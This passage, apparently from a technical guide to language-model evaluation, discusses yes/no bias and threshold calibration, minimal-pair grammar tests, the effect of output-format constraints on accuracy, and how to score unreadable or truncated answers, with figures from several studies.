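
The lean towards one answer can be extreme. *Establishing vocabulary tests as a benchmark for evaluating large language models* asked models from 2023 whether strings of letters were real words. On the Spanish test, Mistral-7B was right about 100% of the real words and 0% of the invented ones, so it apparently said "yes" to everything. On the English test, it was right about 95% of the invented words. The Spanish result could mean that the model didn't know which words were real, or that it knew but leaned heavily towards "yes". Comparing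 p for real and invented words would help show which explanation is correct.

### What does a corrected threshold use?

*Calibrate Before Use*, a 2021 paper on GPT-3 and similar models, introduced contextual calibration, a correction that needs no labelled answers. The evaluator replaces the question in the prompt with a content-free input such as "N/A" and keeps the rest. Any remaining preference for one option presumably comes from the prompt or the model. As with PMI, the evaluator then divides each option's probability after the real question by its probability after the content-free input.

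Suppose the model says "yes" with p = 0.80 for "N/A" and p = 0.70 for a real question. The corrected scores are 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 for "yes" and 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 for "no", so the answer becomes "no". In general, if c is the value of p after the content-free input, "yes" wins when

p / c > (1 − p) / (1 − c)

which simplifies to p > c. For yes/no questions, contextual calibration therefore amounts to moving the threshold from 0.5 to c. It leaves the ranking of the questions as it was.

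On AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic, *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that accuracy with this correction came close to accuracy with its best available setting. The choice of content-free input affected accuracy, but many choices worked well.

No input is guaranteed to be free of content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a test that asks whether a sentence answers a question. If both contain "N/A", they match, and the model favours the answer that one follows from the other. The correction then adjusts for a preference the model doesn't have on real questions.

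Bhatt and Ivanova compared two corrections. The first measures the model's preference between yes and no after only the token that marks the beginning of a text. The second takes the average gap between log P(yes) and log P(no) on 80% of the questions, then shifts the scores of the other 20% by that amount so that an average question favours neither answer. They repeated this five times so that each question was in the 20% once. The table gives relative changes in average bias and accuracy. A change of −100% in bias removes it, and a larger decrease reverses it.

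| Questions | Solved examples | No-prompt correction: bias | Accuracy | Average-gap correction: bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | None | −151% | −13.1% | −102% | +1.4% |
| Described situation | None | −136% | −6.1% | −91% | +2.1% |
| General knowledge | Two | −56% | +2.1% | −93% | +7.2% |
| Described situation | Two | −208% | −0.9% | −106% | +5.3% |

The no-prompt correction often made results worse. In the last row, it reversed the direction of the average bias and made it slightly larger. This isn't a fair test of contextual calibration, which keeps the prompt around the content-free input and can therefore detect bias that the prompt causes.

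The average-gap correction worked much better, but it uses more information. It assumes that about half the answers are "yes", which was true of these tests by design, although it doesn't use the answer to any individual question. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 questions have the answer "yes" and a model ranks them all above the others. A correction that made the model answer "yes" 500 times would cause 400 errors and give an accuracy of 60%, compared with 90% for always answering "no".

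A third approach is to choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on questions with known answers. If these are the test questions, the evaluator has used the answer key to help the model, and the score is only the best that any threshold could have achieved. Choosing the threshold on a separate labelled sample avoids this, but then the evaluator should use the same sample for every model being compared.

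### The same scoring in depression ratings

Lin's study shows how these choices affect decisions about individual people. Its questions have four options instead of two, but it still sums the probabilities of each option's spellings, records the option mass and rescales. Eleven open models read transcripts of 189 interviews and rated how often each participant had eight symptoms of depression, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A total of 10 or more counts as a positive screen. The participants had filled in the same questionnaire themselves, and their answers served as the reference for each interview.

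Lin combined the models with different instructions, answer formats, views of the transcript and scoring rules to create 880 "raters", and applied all of them to every interview. Each reply began with the cue "Answer:" or "Score:", and the models wrote no reasoning.

One of the two scoring rules takes the most probable option, and the other takes the expected value, which is the average of the options weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.40, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30. The most probable option is 0, but the expected value is 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.90 = 1.35. If all eight symptoms had these probabilities, the first rule would give a total of 0 and the second a total of 10.8, which is a positive screen.

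Such large disagreements must have been rare. With everything else fixed, switching between the two rules changed a median of 4% of screening decisions, and 3% in a further 86 interviews. Other choices mattered far more in the original interviews:

| Change | Median share of decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Most probable option instead of expected value | 4% |
| Letters instead of digits | 13% |
| Order of the answer letters reversed | 20% |
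| One overall rating instead of eight symptoms | 24% |
| A different model | 35% |

The median option mass was at least 0.99 for nine of the models, and 0.89 and 0.91 for the other two. The 4% is therefore weak evidence about prompts where a model would usually write something other than an option. A high option mass also did not make a model accurate. Phi-3.5 mini had a median option mass of 1.00 but a median AUC of 0.63, while gpt-oss 20B had a lower option mass, 0.91, and a higher AUC, 0.81.

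The threshold had a much larger effect than the scoring rule. In their typical configurations, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked participants about equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. But they flagged very different numbers of people. Out of every 100 participants, 30 had a positive screen by their own report. Qwen flagged 24 participants and missed 14 of those 30, while Mistral flagged 80 and missed one, which implies accuracies of 78% and 48%. Mistral's ratings were higher overall, as in the invented example of yes-bias.

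Lin then reset each rater's threshold so that the rater flagged about the right share of 40 labelled participants. Average accuracy on the other participants rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two raters disagreed about a person fell from 40% to 20%. A rule that never flagged anyone would have been right about 70% of the time, so most of the gain comes from no longer flagging far too many people. The remaining disagreement is about which people to flag, and moving a threshold can't fix that because it doesn't change how each rater ranks them.

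The corrections also didn't always carry over to new data. When Lin subtracted each rater's average error in the first set of interviews from its scores in the second, the median share flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% of participants who had a positive screen. Thresholds chosen to match the share of positive screens in the first set did better, flagging 37%.

### Do yes/no answers show what a model knows about grammar?

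Linguists have argued about a similar problem. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether English sentences were grammatically correct. They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight grammatical phenomena. They asked each model about each sentence ten times, which produced 2,400 written answers.

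The models were right 57.2% of the time and said "yes" 74.7% of the time. The model davinci3 said "yes" in 89.1% of its answers, so it did very well on grammatical sentences and very badly on ungrammatical ones. The models also changed their answers when asked again. Dentella and colleagues argue that someone who has learned a grammar rule should consistently recognise violations of it, and that these models therefore lack human-like knowledge of language. For comparison, they gave the same sentences to 80 native speakers.

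Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, object to asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct, because a speaker can use a rule without being able to talk about it. The question also tests whether the model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They instead paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test (a minimal pair) and checked, without asking a yes/no question, whether the model gave the grammatical version a higher probability.

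On this test the models scored at or near 100% for every phenomenon except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired…". People were right about only 47.1% of those sentences. The more surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, meaning less probable under the model, the less often people tended to accept it. The correlation was −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

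They also questioned the answer key. For example, 43% of participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counts as ungrammatical. Some of the answers scored as errors may therefore reflect differences in how participants speak.

In the original study, the models wrote their answers freely, while people pressed C for correct or N for not correct. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues still prompted the models for judgements but gave them the C-or-N instruction. The yes-bias disappeared for davinci3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but not for davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were then more accurate than people by the original answer key. But davinci3 stayed close to chance, so its yes-bias can't have been the only reason for its poor judgements.

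Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied in 2024 that applying different standards to people and models overestimates the models. The people did judge one sentence at a time, while the probability test compared two versions of each sentence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of the debate, nevertheless concludes that the minimal-pair results strongly qualify the original negative findings.

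Both results can be true, because judging a single sentence requires a threshold and comparing a pair doesn't. An earlier paper, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), used both methods. It compared the probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair, and also asked about each sentence separately and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Suppose a model gives p = 0.80 for the grammatical sentence and 0.65 for the ungrammatical one. It answers "yes" to both, so it gets one of the two judgements wrong, even though it gives the grammatical sentence the higher p. Comparing p within each pair would remove the effect of a constant yes-bias while still using the model's answers to a question. If the model then did well, the threshold was the main cause of its errors.

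An evaluator probably couldn't replace the yes/no question with a threshold on sentence probability. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) studied 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese and found that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they aren't in matched pairs. A sentence's probability also depends on its length, its words and what it describes, so "I eated an apple" could easily be more probable than a long, correct sentence about a manuscript. High accuracy on minimal pairs is good evidence that a model is sensitive to a grammatical rule, but it doesn't show that the model could find the errors in a student's essay.

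### Sentence probability and prompted choice in Ukrainian

In a larger comparison of the two methods, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) tested 19 open models on 1,444 minimal pairs in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*. They compared the total log-probabilities of the two sentences in each pair. They then showed the model both sentences, labelled A and B, and asked which followed standard Ukrainian. To score this question, they compared the probabilities of the two letters without having the model write anything.

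This design avoids yes-bias, but a model can still favor one letter. The researchers therefore asked about every pair of sentences twice, once in each order. Order consistency is the share of pairs for which the model preferred the same sentence both times. Ten of the 19 models had an order consistency below 5%, meaning that they nearly always chose the same letter.

For the prompted score, an answer counts as right if the correct letter's log-probability, averaged over the two orders, is higher than the wrong letter's. The table compares this score with the accuracy a model would get if each order were scored separately by the letter it prefers. That accuracy can be calculated from the published results, because a model that chooses the same letter in both orders is right in exactly one of them.

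| Model | Order consistency | One order at a time | Both orders averaged | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 0% | 50% | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| Lapa 12B, base | 0% | 50% | 75.8% | 88.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 19% | 60% | 84.6% | 80.1% |
| Lapa, instruction-tuned | 57% | 78% | 98.6% | 88.6% |

Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that, for models with low consistency, the prompted score reflects a preference for a position and not knowledge of grammar. This is true of a single question, where Lapa's base model would do no better than chance, but not of the averaged score. A constant preference for A raises the margin when A is correct and lowers it by the same amount when B is correct, so averaging cancels it out. A model with only that preference would score about 50% after averaging, as Qwen2.5-1.5B nearly does. Gemma's 84.6% suggests that its letter probabilities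 contained considerable information about which sentence was right, but that a strong preference for one letter hid it.

The researchers compared the two methods only for the four models with consistency above 60%, all instruction-tuned. For three, the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. For the fourth, Gemma 3 4B, only sentence probability gave the right answer on 10.4% of pairs, and only prompting did on 6.9%. The gap is much smaller than in the English dispute, perhaps because both methods here compared two sentences.

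Sentence probability had its own weakness with the Ukrainian vocative, the form of a name used to address someone ("Oleh" becomes "Olezhe"). The models gave the correct form the higher probability in only 15.3% of pairs, compared with 95.1% for subject-verb agreement, partly because the vocative usually takes more tokens. Dividing each sentence's score by its number of tokens raised Lapa's base model from 56% to 95% on the vocative, but it lowered the models' average accuracy on each of the other five phenomena.

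Another reason is that probability reflects common usage, which may differ from the official standard. The models did worst on borrowed expressions that Ukrainian speakers often use although reference books reject them. With a prompt, researchers can ask about the standard directly, which may be why the instruction-tuned Lapa model scored 10 points higher with prompting than with sentence probability.

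## Does asking for a fixed answer format change the result?

Many evaluators avoid searching through free text by telling the model how to write its answer, for example in `\boxed{}` or as JSON, a text format with named fields. The model can ignore these instructions, but under constrained decoding, software stops it from writing anything that breaks the format. Both methods can change the answer itself because they affect what the model writes, whereas changing the extraction rule for a finished response can change only whether it is marked correct.

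At each step of constrained decoding, the software assigns zero probability to every token that would break the format. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum and picks the next token as usual.

Suppose a model has worked out what Janet earns from her eggs and is about to state the result. The next token is "$" with probability 0.60, "18" with 0.30, "20" with 0.06 and some other word with 0.04. If the format allows only digits, the allowed tokens have a total probability Z of 0.36, and dividing by Z raises the probability of "18" to 0.83, so the constraint has the same effect as deleting a dollar sign afterwards.

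But if the format puts the answer field before the reasoning, the model must output a number before it has done the arithmetic. If it outputs 20, no extraction rule can recover the 18 it would have reached by reasoning first.

### A 73-point gap on one civics test

In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one model twice on the same four-option civics questions. In the first run, the software sent only the question and used a pattern to find an option letter in the reply. In the second, it told the model to end with its letter in `\boxed{}` and marked a reply wrong if it had no readable box. The model scored 20.8% in the first run and 93.9% in the second.

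The paper attributes this to the change in extraction method, but the prompt changed too, so the two runs produced different responses. The model could clearly answer questions on this material, and leaving out an instruction about boxes is unlikely to have made it choose the wrong option on most of them. The bare prompt probably led to rambling replies from which the pattern extracted the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues report that the model kept writing past its answer, and that the pattern once returned "W", which wasn't an option. The same pattern might have worked well on replies that ended in a box. Applying the pattern to the saved boxed replies would show how much of the gap remains when the prompt is fixed.

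### An example that one model copied

A format request can also make answers harder to extract. An early OpenTWBench prompt lettered the options A to D but used 甲 in its example of the answer format. The characters 甲, 乙, 丙 and 丁 are traditional Chinese labels that work like A, B, C and D. Mistral-Large-675B copied the example and answered in these characters throughout. It scored 58.2%, the lowest of the models tested at the time. On one subject, 827 of its 828 replies that could not be parsed contained an answer in the wrong characters.

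Converting those characters to letters gave a predicted score of 83.4%. Huang and colleagues then rewrote the prompt to ask for one of A, B, C or D, with no example letter, and the model scored 83.9%, the highest in the group. The two scores differ by only half a point, so the example had changed how the model wrote its answers but had hardly affected which answers it chose.

The same faulty prompt cost Qwen3.8-27B only 17 of 60,389 responses, so it changed the ranking as well as the scores.

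### The dispute over "Let Me Speak Freely?"

In 2024, researchers argued over whether format requirements damage a model's reasoning. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared four procedures:

- an ordinary written answer
- a request for JSON or a similar format with named fields
- JSON mode, a setting in which the provider's software ensures that the output is JSON
- an ordinary answer that a second call converts to the required format.

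"Let Me Speak Freely?" (Tam et al., 2024) tested models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku with nine combinations of task description and format wording, and concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning but can help with classification. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.6% with ordinary text and 49.3% when asked for JSON. But on a medical test with 49 possible diagnoses, JSON mode raised Gemini 1.5 Flash from 41.6% to 84.9%.

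The largest losses had more specific causes. On a task that asked for the last letters of several names, joined together, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% with text but 1.8% in JSON mode, where every reply put the answer before the reasoning. This order made the answers themselves worse, and a different JSON layout could have fixed the problem.

Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when it was asked for JSON, but about 60% of its JSON replies were unreadable. If those counted as wrong, it couldn't have scored much above 40% however well it reasoned. Tam and colleagues say unreadable replies weren't the main cause of the losses. That holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had only 0.13% unreadable replies, but not for Claude 3 Haiku.

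The comparison also depended on how answers were extracted from the ordinary text. The main comparison used a second model to extract them, which gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a score of 75.5% on GSM8K. Extracting them with a pattern that required a number straight after "The final answer is" lowered the score to 43.7%. That is below the 49.3% for JSON, so relying on the pattern would have reversed the conclusion for this model.

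The company .txt, which develops software for constrained decoding, published a reply titled *Say What You Mean*. In it, Kurt objected that the prompts for free and structured answers were too different to compare. One JSON-mode prompt told the model "You must use the tool", but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields. Kurt also rescored one saved set of last-letter responses. Measured accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with the second model, and 61% with a set of patterns extended to cover the missed answers.

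Kurt then reran three tasks on Llama-3-8B with prompts that showed the required structure. Constrained decoding scored slightly higher than unconstrained decoding on all three: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking objects that people swap. The last-letter test had 150 questions, so the 4-point gain is six answers. These results are good evidence that constrained decoding need not greatly reduce accuracy, at least for this model.

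However, as Castillo (2024) points out in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, the unconstrained prompts for GSM8K and last letters also asked for JSON, so Kurt's comparison on those tasks tested the effect of constraining the output, not of asking for the format. Castillo rewrote the prompts so that the unconstrained answers were ordinary text, and still found little difference for Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o-mini also scored about the same both ways on GSM8K and last letters, but on the swapping task it scored 95.1% with free text and 89.8% with constrained JSON. Adding three solved examples widened the gap, with scores of 92.7% and 65.9% respectively.

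### Is the cost in the request or the constraint?

Verma separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by testing free text, a request for JSON, and a request for JSON enforced by constrained decoding. The test used 200 GSM8K questions and five random seeds.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
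| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for a fixed answer format raised two models' scores and lowered the third by 3.4 points. Enforcing the format then lowered all three scores, with Llama losing 25.3 points. Verma concludes that the constraint causes the loss, but the evidence comes mainly from Llama, since Qwen lost only 1.2 points and the gpt-oss score under enforcement is noisy.

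In an earlier run, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% with free text because Verma had left its thinking mode on and the responses hit the generation cap before reaching an answer. If this had gone unnoticed, requesting JSON would have seemed to more than triple the model's accuracy.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested six open models on competition mathematics, graduate science and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. In 36 of the 39 combinations of model, test and format with a significant loss, the loss was significant with the request alone.

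One study tried to measure reasoning separately from compliance with the requested format. When the researchers couldn't parse a reply in that format, they searched its text for an answer instead of automatically marking it wrong, and a language model graded the mathematics. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free text. The lower accuracy therefore came from more wrong answers, which better parsing wouldn't have fixed.

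One reason may be that models reason less when they have to fill in fields. The structured response was shorter in 71% of pairs, and accuracy fell most where the length changed most. Having the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call was significantly better than a single structured reply in 42 of 72 comparisons, and worse in two.

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off. Requesting JSON raised its score by 4.2 points on Verma's GSM8K questions but lowered it by 9.1 points on the competition mathematics in *The Format Tax*. The studies used different questions, prompts and scoring, so difficulty may not fully explain the opposite results. But even for this one model, neither the request nor the constraint explains the results of every test.

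The newer closed models that Lee and colleagues tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a fixed format. The same was true of GPT-5.4 nano, but enforcing XML cut its mathematics score by 59 points. It filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" without doing the calculation. Enforcing JSON caused no such loss, perhaps because OpenAI trained the model for structured output mainly on JSON.

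### When constraints raise scores

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) compared constrained and unconstrained output using the same prompt and required format, and found that constraints almost never lowered accuracy. They counted unreadable replies as wrong, which *The Format Tax* did not. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K when only asked for JSON and 86.7% when constrained to it, because the program could read only 0.2% of its unconstrained replies. The failures included valid JSON inside a Markdown code block, which a person could easily read.

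Dividing the unconstrained score by the parse rate gives the accuracy on readable replies alone:

| Model | Unconstrained score | Parse rate | Accuracy on readable replies | Constrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1% | 58.7% | 72% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 62.6% | 91% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.6% | 28.5% | 62% | 63.4% |

The last two columns nearly match, so most of the gain probably came from making answers easier to extract. An extraction rule that accepts more formats might have achieved a similar gain without changing the model's output.

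The paper also gives a proof that constraints can't hurt under certain conditions. Suppose the reasoning is fixed and the format permits the correct answer y, made up of m tokens. Then

P(y with constraint) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₘ)

Each Z is at most 1, so the probability of y can't fall. This argument doesn't cover reasoning written inside the constrained format, where the constraint may change the reasoning itself. It also relies on counting correct answers in a forbidden format as wrong, so it can't show that a constrained model is more accurate than an unconstrained one with a better extraction rule.

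By the same reasoning, enforcing a format should barely change accuracy if the model already follows it. Verma found this when models were asked to call a software function. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B always wrote valid calls, and enforcing the format changed their accuracy by 0.0 points.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a very different result. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries, and every entry was valid JSON whether or not the format was enforced. Without enforcement, 91.5% of the entries were correct, compared with 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's length, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. If the prompts and settings were identical, the enforced format must have forbidden something that the validity check accepted, such as different spacing or a different order of fields, because otherwise the software would have had almost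 nothing to block. Parsing can't explain the drop in accuracy, because the program could read every entry.

Constraints can also correct mistakes. On the last-letter task, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues required answers of exactly four letters, one for each name in the question. In one case the model listed o, y, a and a in its reasoning but answered "oya", while with the constraint it answered "oyaa". The requirement raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0% when the model reasoned freely first, but enforcing JSON alone did not raise it. Some of the gain came from removing spaces between letters, which normalisation could also do. But a careful reader would mark "oya" wrong, so in such cases the constraint improves the answer instead of just making it readable.

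Applying the constraint only after the reasoning avoids many of the risks. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the same group let the model reason freely and enforced the format only when it was about to stop. On GSM8K, the same Llama 3 8B reasoning scored 66.2% when a pattern match on a set phrase extracted the answer, 74.7% when a second model extracted it, and 77.9% with the late constraint. As with an answer cue, though, the extra step may sometimes produce an answer that does not appear in the reasoning.

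### When is the format part of the ability?

If a model's output goes straight into a calendar program, an entry the program can't read is a failure even when a person could understand it. An evaluation of this job should therefore count format errors against the model and use the same constraints as the finished product. On a civics exam, putting the answer in a box only makes marking easier, so a low score for leaving out the box is weak evidence about how well the model knows civics.

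Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, a model adapted for Taiwan, put its answer in a box on only 32.2% of OpenTWBench's exam questions and scored 16.5% when only boxed answers counted. With a looser extraction pattern, it scored 47.9%. About 51% of its boxed answers were right (16.5 / 32.2), which suggests that the looser score is closer to the model's true accuracy, assuming it didn't mainly box answers to the easier questions. Huang and colleagues now publish both scores, with the boxed one as the official result.

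Penalising format errors is fair only if the prompt makes the format clear. A model that answers 甲 after seeing 甲 in the example has arguably followed the instructions, and nobody could follow an instruction to use a tool that the prompt doesn't name.

Even where the format matters, following it needs to be scored separately from correctness. In Verma's function-calling test, enforcing the format raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but only 57.5% of the calls were correct.

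## How should missing and unfinished answers be counted?

Even with a clear format request, some responses contain no answer that the extraction rule can read. The model may have refused, run out of tokens or answered in a form the rule doesn't cover. The evaluator still has to do something with the question, and there are five common policies:

- Mark the response wrong. The marker rule for GSM8K in lm-evaluation-harness returns the string "[invalid]", as Lyu notes, and that can't match any key.
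- Drop the question from the total, as the pipeline in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* does.
- Pick an option at random, as MMLU-Pro's own evaluation code does. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, describe this as standard for multiple-choice tests.
- Try a looser rule. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, look for a box, then a phrase such as "The answer is", then a code block, and finally use rules specific to each task.
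- Force an answer by adding an answer cue and having the model continue.

Evaluators also combine these methods. *Promptception* (2025) first uses a pattern to find the answer letter, then has a second model look for it in the remaining responses, and marks any responses still without a letter as wrong.

Each policy amounts to an assumption about how often the missing answers would have been right. Let c be the share of all questions with a readable, correct answer, q the parse rate, and g the accuracy credited to the missing answers. Then

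**score = c + (1 − q)·g**

Marking missing answers wrong sets g to 0. Replacing them with random guesses among k options sets g to 1/k on average. Dropping them gives a score of c/q, the accuracy on the readable answers, which is equivalent to setting g to that value. Loosening the extraction rule or forcing an answer is an attempt to measure g instead of assuming it.

### One hundred responses

Suppose a model responds to 100 four-option questions. The extraction rule extracts an answer from 80 of the responses, and 60 of those answers are right. Of the other 20 responses, eight state an answer in a form the rule doesn't cover, and six of these are right. The last 12 ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. A careful reader would therefore count 66 answers as correct.

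Suppose also that the looser rule correctly extracts the eight stated answers but extracts a stray letter from each of the 12 unfinished responses, and that three of those letters happen to match the answer key.

| Policy | Credit for the 20 missing answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark as wrong | 0 | 60% |
| Guess at random | 5 on average | 65% |
| Looser rule | 6 + 3 | 69% |
| Drop | equivalent to 15 | 75% |

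Random guessing comes closest to 66% here, but only by coincidence, since with ten options instead of four it would add two points instead of five. It also adds noise, because the number of correct guesses among 20 has a standard deviation of about 1.9. An evaluator who wants this policy can avoid the noise by adding the expected credit, (1 − q)/k, instead of drawing letters.

Forcing an answer isn't in the table because the result would depend on what the model wrote next.

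### Responses that hit the generation cap

Some missing answers result from the evaluator's cap on response length. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions with different caps, keeping the prompts, decoding and extraction rule fixed. Truncation is the share of responses that reached the cap.

| Cap, in tokens | Accuracy | Truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
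| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With a limit of eight tokens, the model got only one answer right, a score so low that the problem is obvious. But 51.55% looks like a plausible score for a weak model, and only the truncation rate shows that cut-off answers lowered it.

A truncated response can still contain the answer. With a 256-token cap, only 40.8% of responses finished, but 51.55% were marked correct, so at least a tenth of all responses were both truncated and marked correct. Most of these had probably stated the answer and continued writing. An evaluator who automatically marked every truncated response wrong would give them no credit.

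Raising the cap further, from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, did not improve accuracy in a second sweep. Seven final answers changed, but only one changed in correctness, from right to wrong. The average response length rose only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, because most responses ended before reaching the cap. On a test like this, a generous cap therefore adds few tokens on average, although an occasional response runs on to the limit.

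But 1,024 tokens is generous only for this model on this test with thinking switched off. With thinking on and a cap of 256, every response from Qwen3-8B was entirely unfinished reasoning. It still scored 8.4%, presumably because the extraction rule found matching numbers in the reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues report that a 1,024-token limit reduced reasoning models' accuracy on basic arithmetic tasks from 72% to 44%, which they call a collapse. The Qwen3 models in their study normally wrote about 2,800 to 3,600 tokens per answer, so the limit must have cut off many answers. The drop is a problem for anyone limited to 1,024 tokens, but it is weak evidence about how well these models do arithmetic.

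Raising the token cap doesn't always help. Huang and colleagues doubled it from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens on OpenTWBench's questions about accounting and auditing law. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points, well within the margin of error, and the run took 1.72 times as long. The share of unreadable responses fell only from 15.9% to 14.0%, because 130 answers were recovered under the larger cap but 103 others were lost.

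Raising the cap can't by itself cut off a response that finished under the smaller one, so those 103 losses must come from other differences between the two runs. Many of the 130 gains probably do too. Only 8% of the responses that hit the cap were stuck in a loop. Most of the others went back and forth between readings of a statute without choosing one. "No answer" is a fair description of those responses, and marking them wrong seems reasonable.

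Verma recommends using a separate sample to raise the cap on response length until almost no responses are cut off and accuracy stops rising. The published score should then come with the cap, typical and extreme response lengths, the share of responses that hit the cap, and the conditions that made the software stop generating.

### How often are the unreadable answers right?

Once the cap is high enough, most of the remaining failures are format errors, and their rate varies widely. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open models on 15 benchmarks, asking them to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer. Below are some of the percentages of responses that their pattern couldn't parse. ARC-Easy has school science questions, GPQA has graduate-level ones, and MATH has competition problems.

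| Model | ARC-Easy | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.3 | 25.2 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.0 | 51.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 98.7 | 83.0 | 6.3 | 54.1 |

Neither a model's size nor its success on another test predicts these figures. Llama-3 70B always followed the format on ARC-Easy but hardly ever did on MATH, where the 8-billion-parameter version followed it much more often. EuroLLM 1.7B gave almost no readable answers on ARC-Easy but had few failures on GSM8K. Responses were capped at 2,048 tokens, so some of the failures on the harder tests are probably unfinished responses.

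The study also had a large model judge every response against the reference answer, including the unreadable ones. Human annotators agreed with 97.5% of a sample of 3,212 verdicts. Dividing the points a model lost to unreadable responses by the share of its responses that were unreadable gives an estimate of g. On GPQA, about 44% of OLMo-3 32B's unreadable responses were right, compared with 17% of Qwen3-32B's and 8% of Llama-3 8B's.

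No fixed policy suits all three models. Marking unreadable responses wrong lowers OLMo's score by 22 points. Scoring them as random guesses among four options would restore only about 13 of those points, and it would give Llama-3 8B about 6 points for unreadable responses that had earned 2.

A high parse rate also doesn't guarantee that extraction worked, because it measures only whether the rule found something. On ARC-Challenge, the pattern found an answer in every Qwen3-32B response, but the score was still 19.5 points too low because the extracted text often didn't match the answer key.

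### Why can accuracy on readable answers mislead?

Dropping the missing answers separates a model's ability to answer correctly from its formatting only if those answers would have been right as often as the readable ones. Often they wouldn't have been, because models tend to write longer and less decisive responses to hard questions.

Verma's sweep provides slight evidence of this. Raising the cap from 512 to 1,024 tokens let about 37 more responses finish, but raised the number of correct answers by only 15. Some of the 37 may already have been marked correct when they were cut off at 512 tokens, so the figures don't give an exact accuracy for the slow responses. Still, 15 is a small gain for a model that answers 93% of all the questions correctly.

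OpenTWBench has clearer evidence. Qwen3.8-27B got 82.19% of the 253,674 scored examination questions right, with a parse rate of 94.34%. It scored 97% to 98% in clinical medicine but 43% to 50% in some law subjects, where parse rates were only 64% to 75%. So the missing answers were concentrated in the subjects where the model scored lowest.

If every missing answer was wrong, the true score is 82.19%. If every one was right, it is 82.19 + 5.66 = 87.85%. In general,

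**c ≤ true score ≤ c + (1 − q)**

provided that the rule reads the other answers correctly. The published 95% interval for this score, 82.04% to 82.34%, covers only the chance involved in which questions are on the test. The range from missing answers is nearly twenty times as wide.

Dropping the missing answers would give 82.19 / 94.34 = 87.12%, close to the top of the range. For that figure to be correct, the missing answers would have to be right 87% of the time. In the law subjects, even the readable answers were right at most 78% of the time (50 / 64). Estimating g separately for each subject would be better, though it still wouldn't account for differences in difficulty within a subject.

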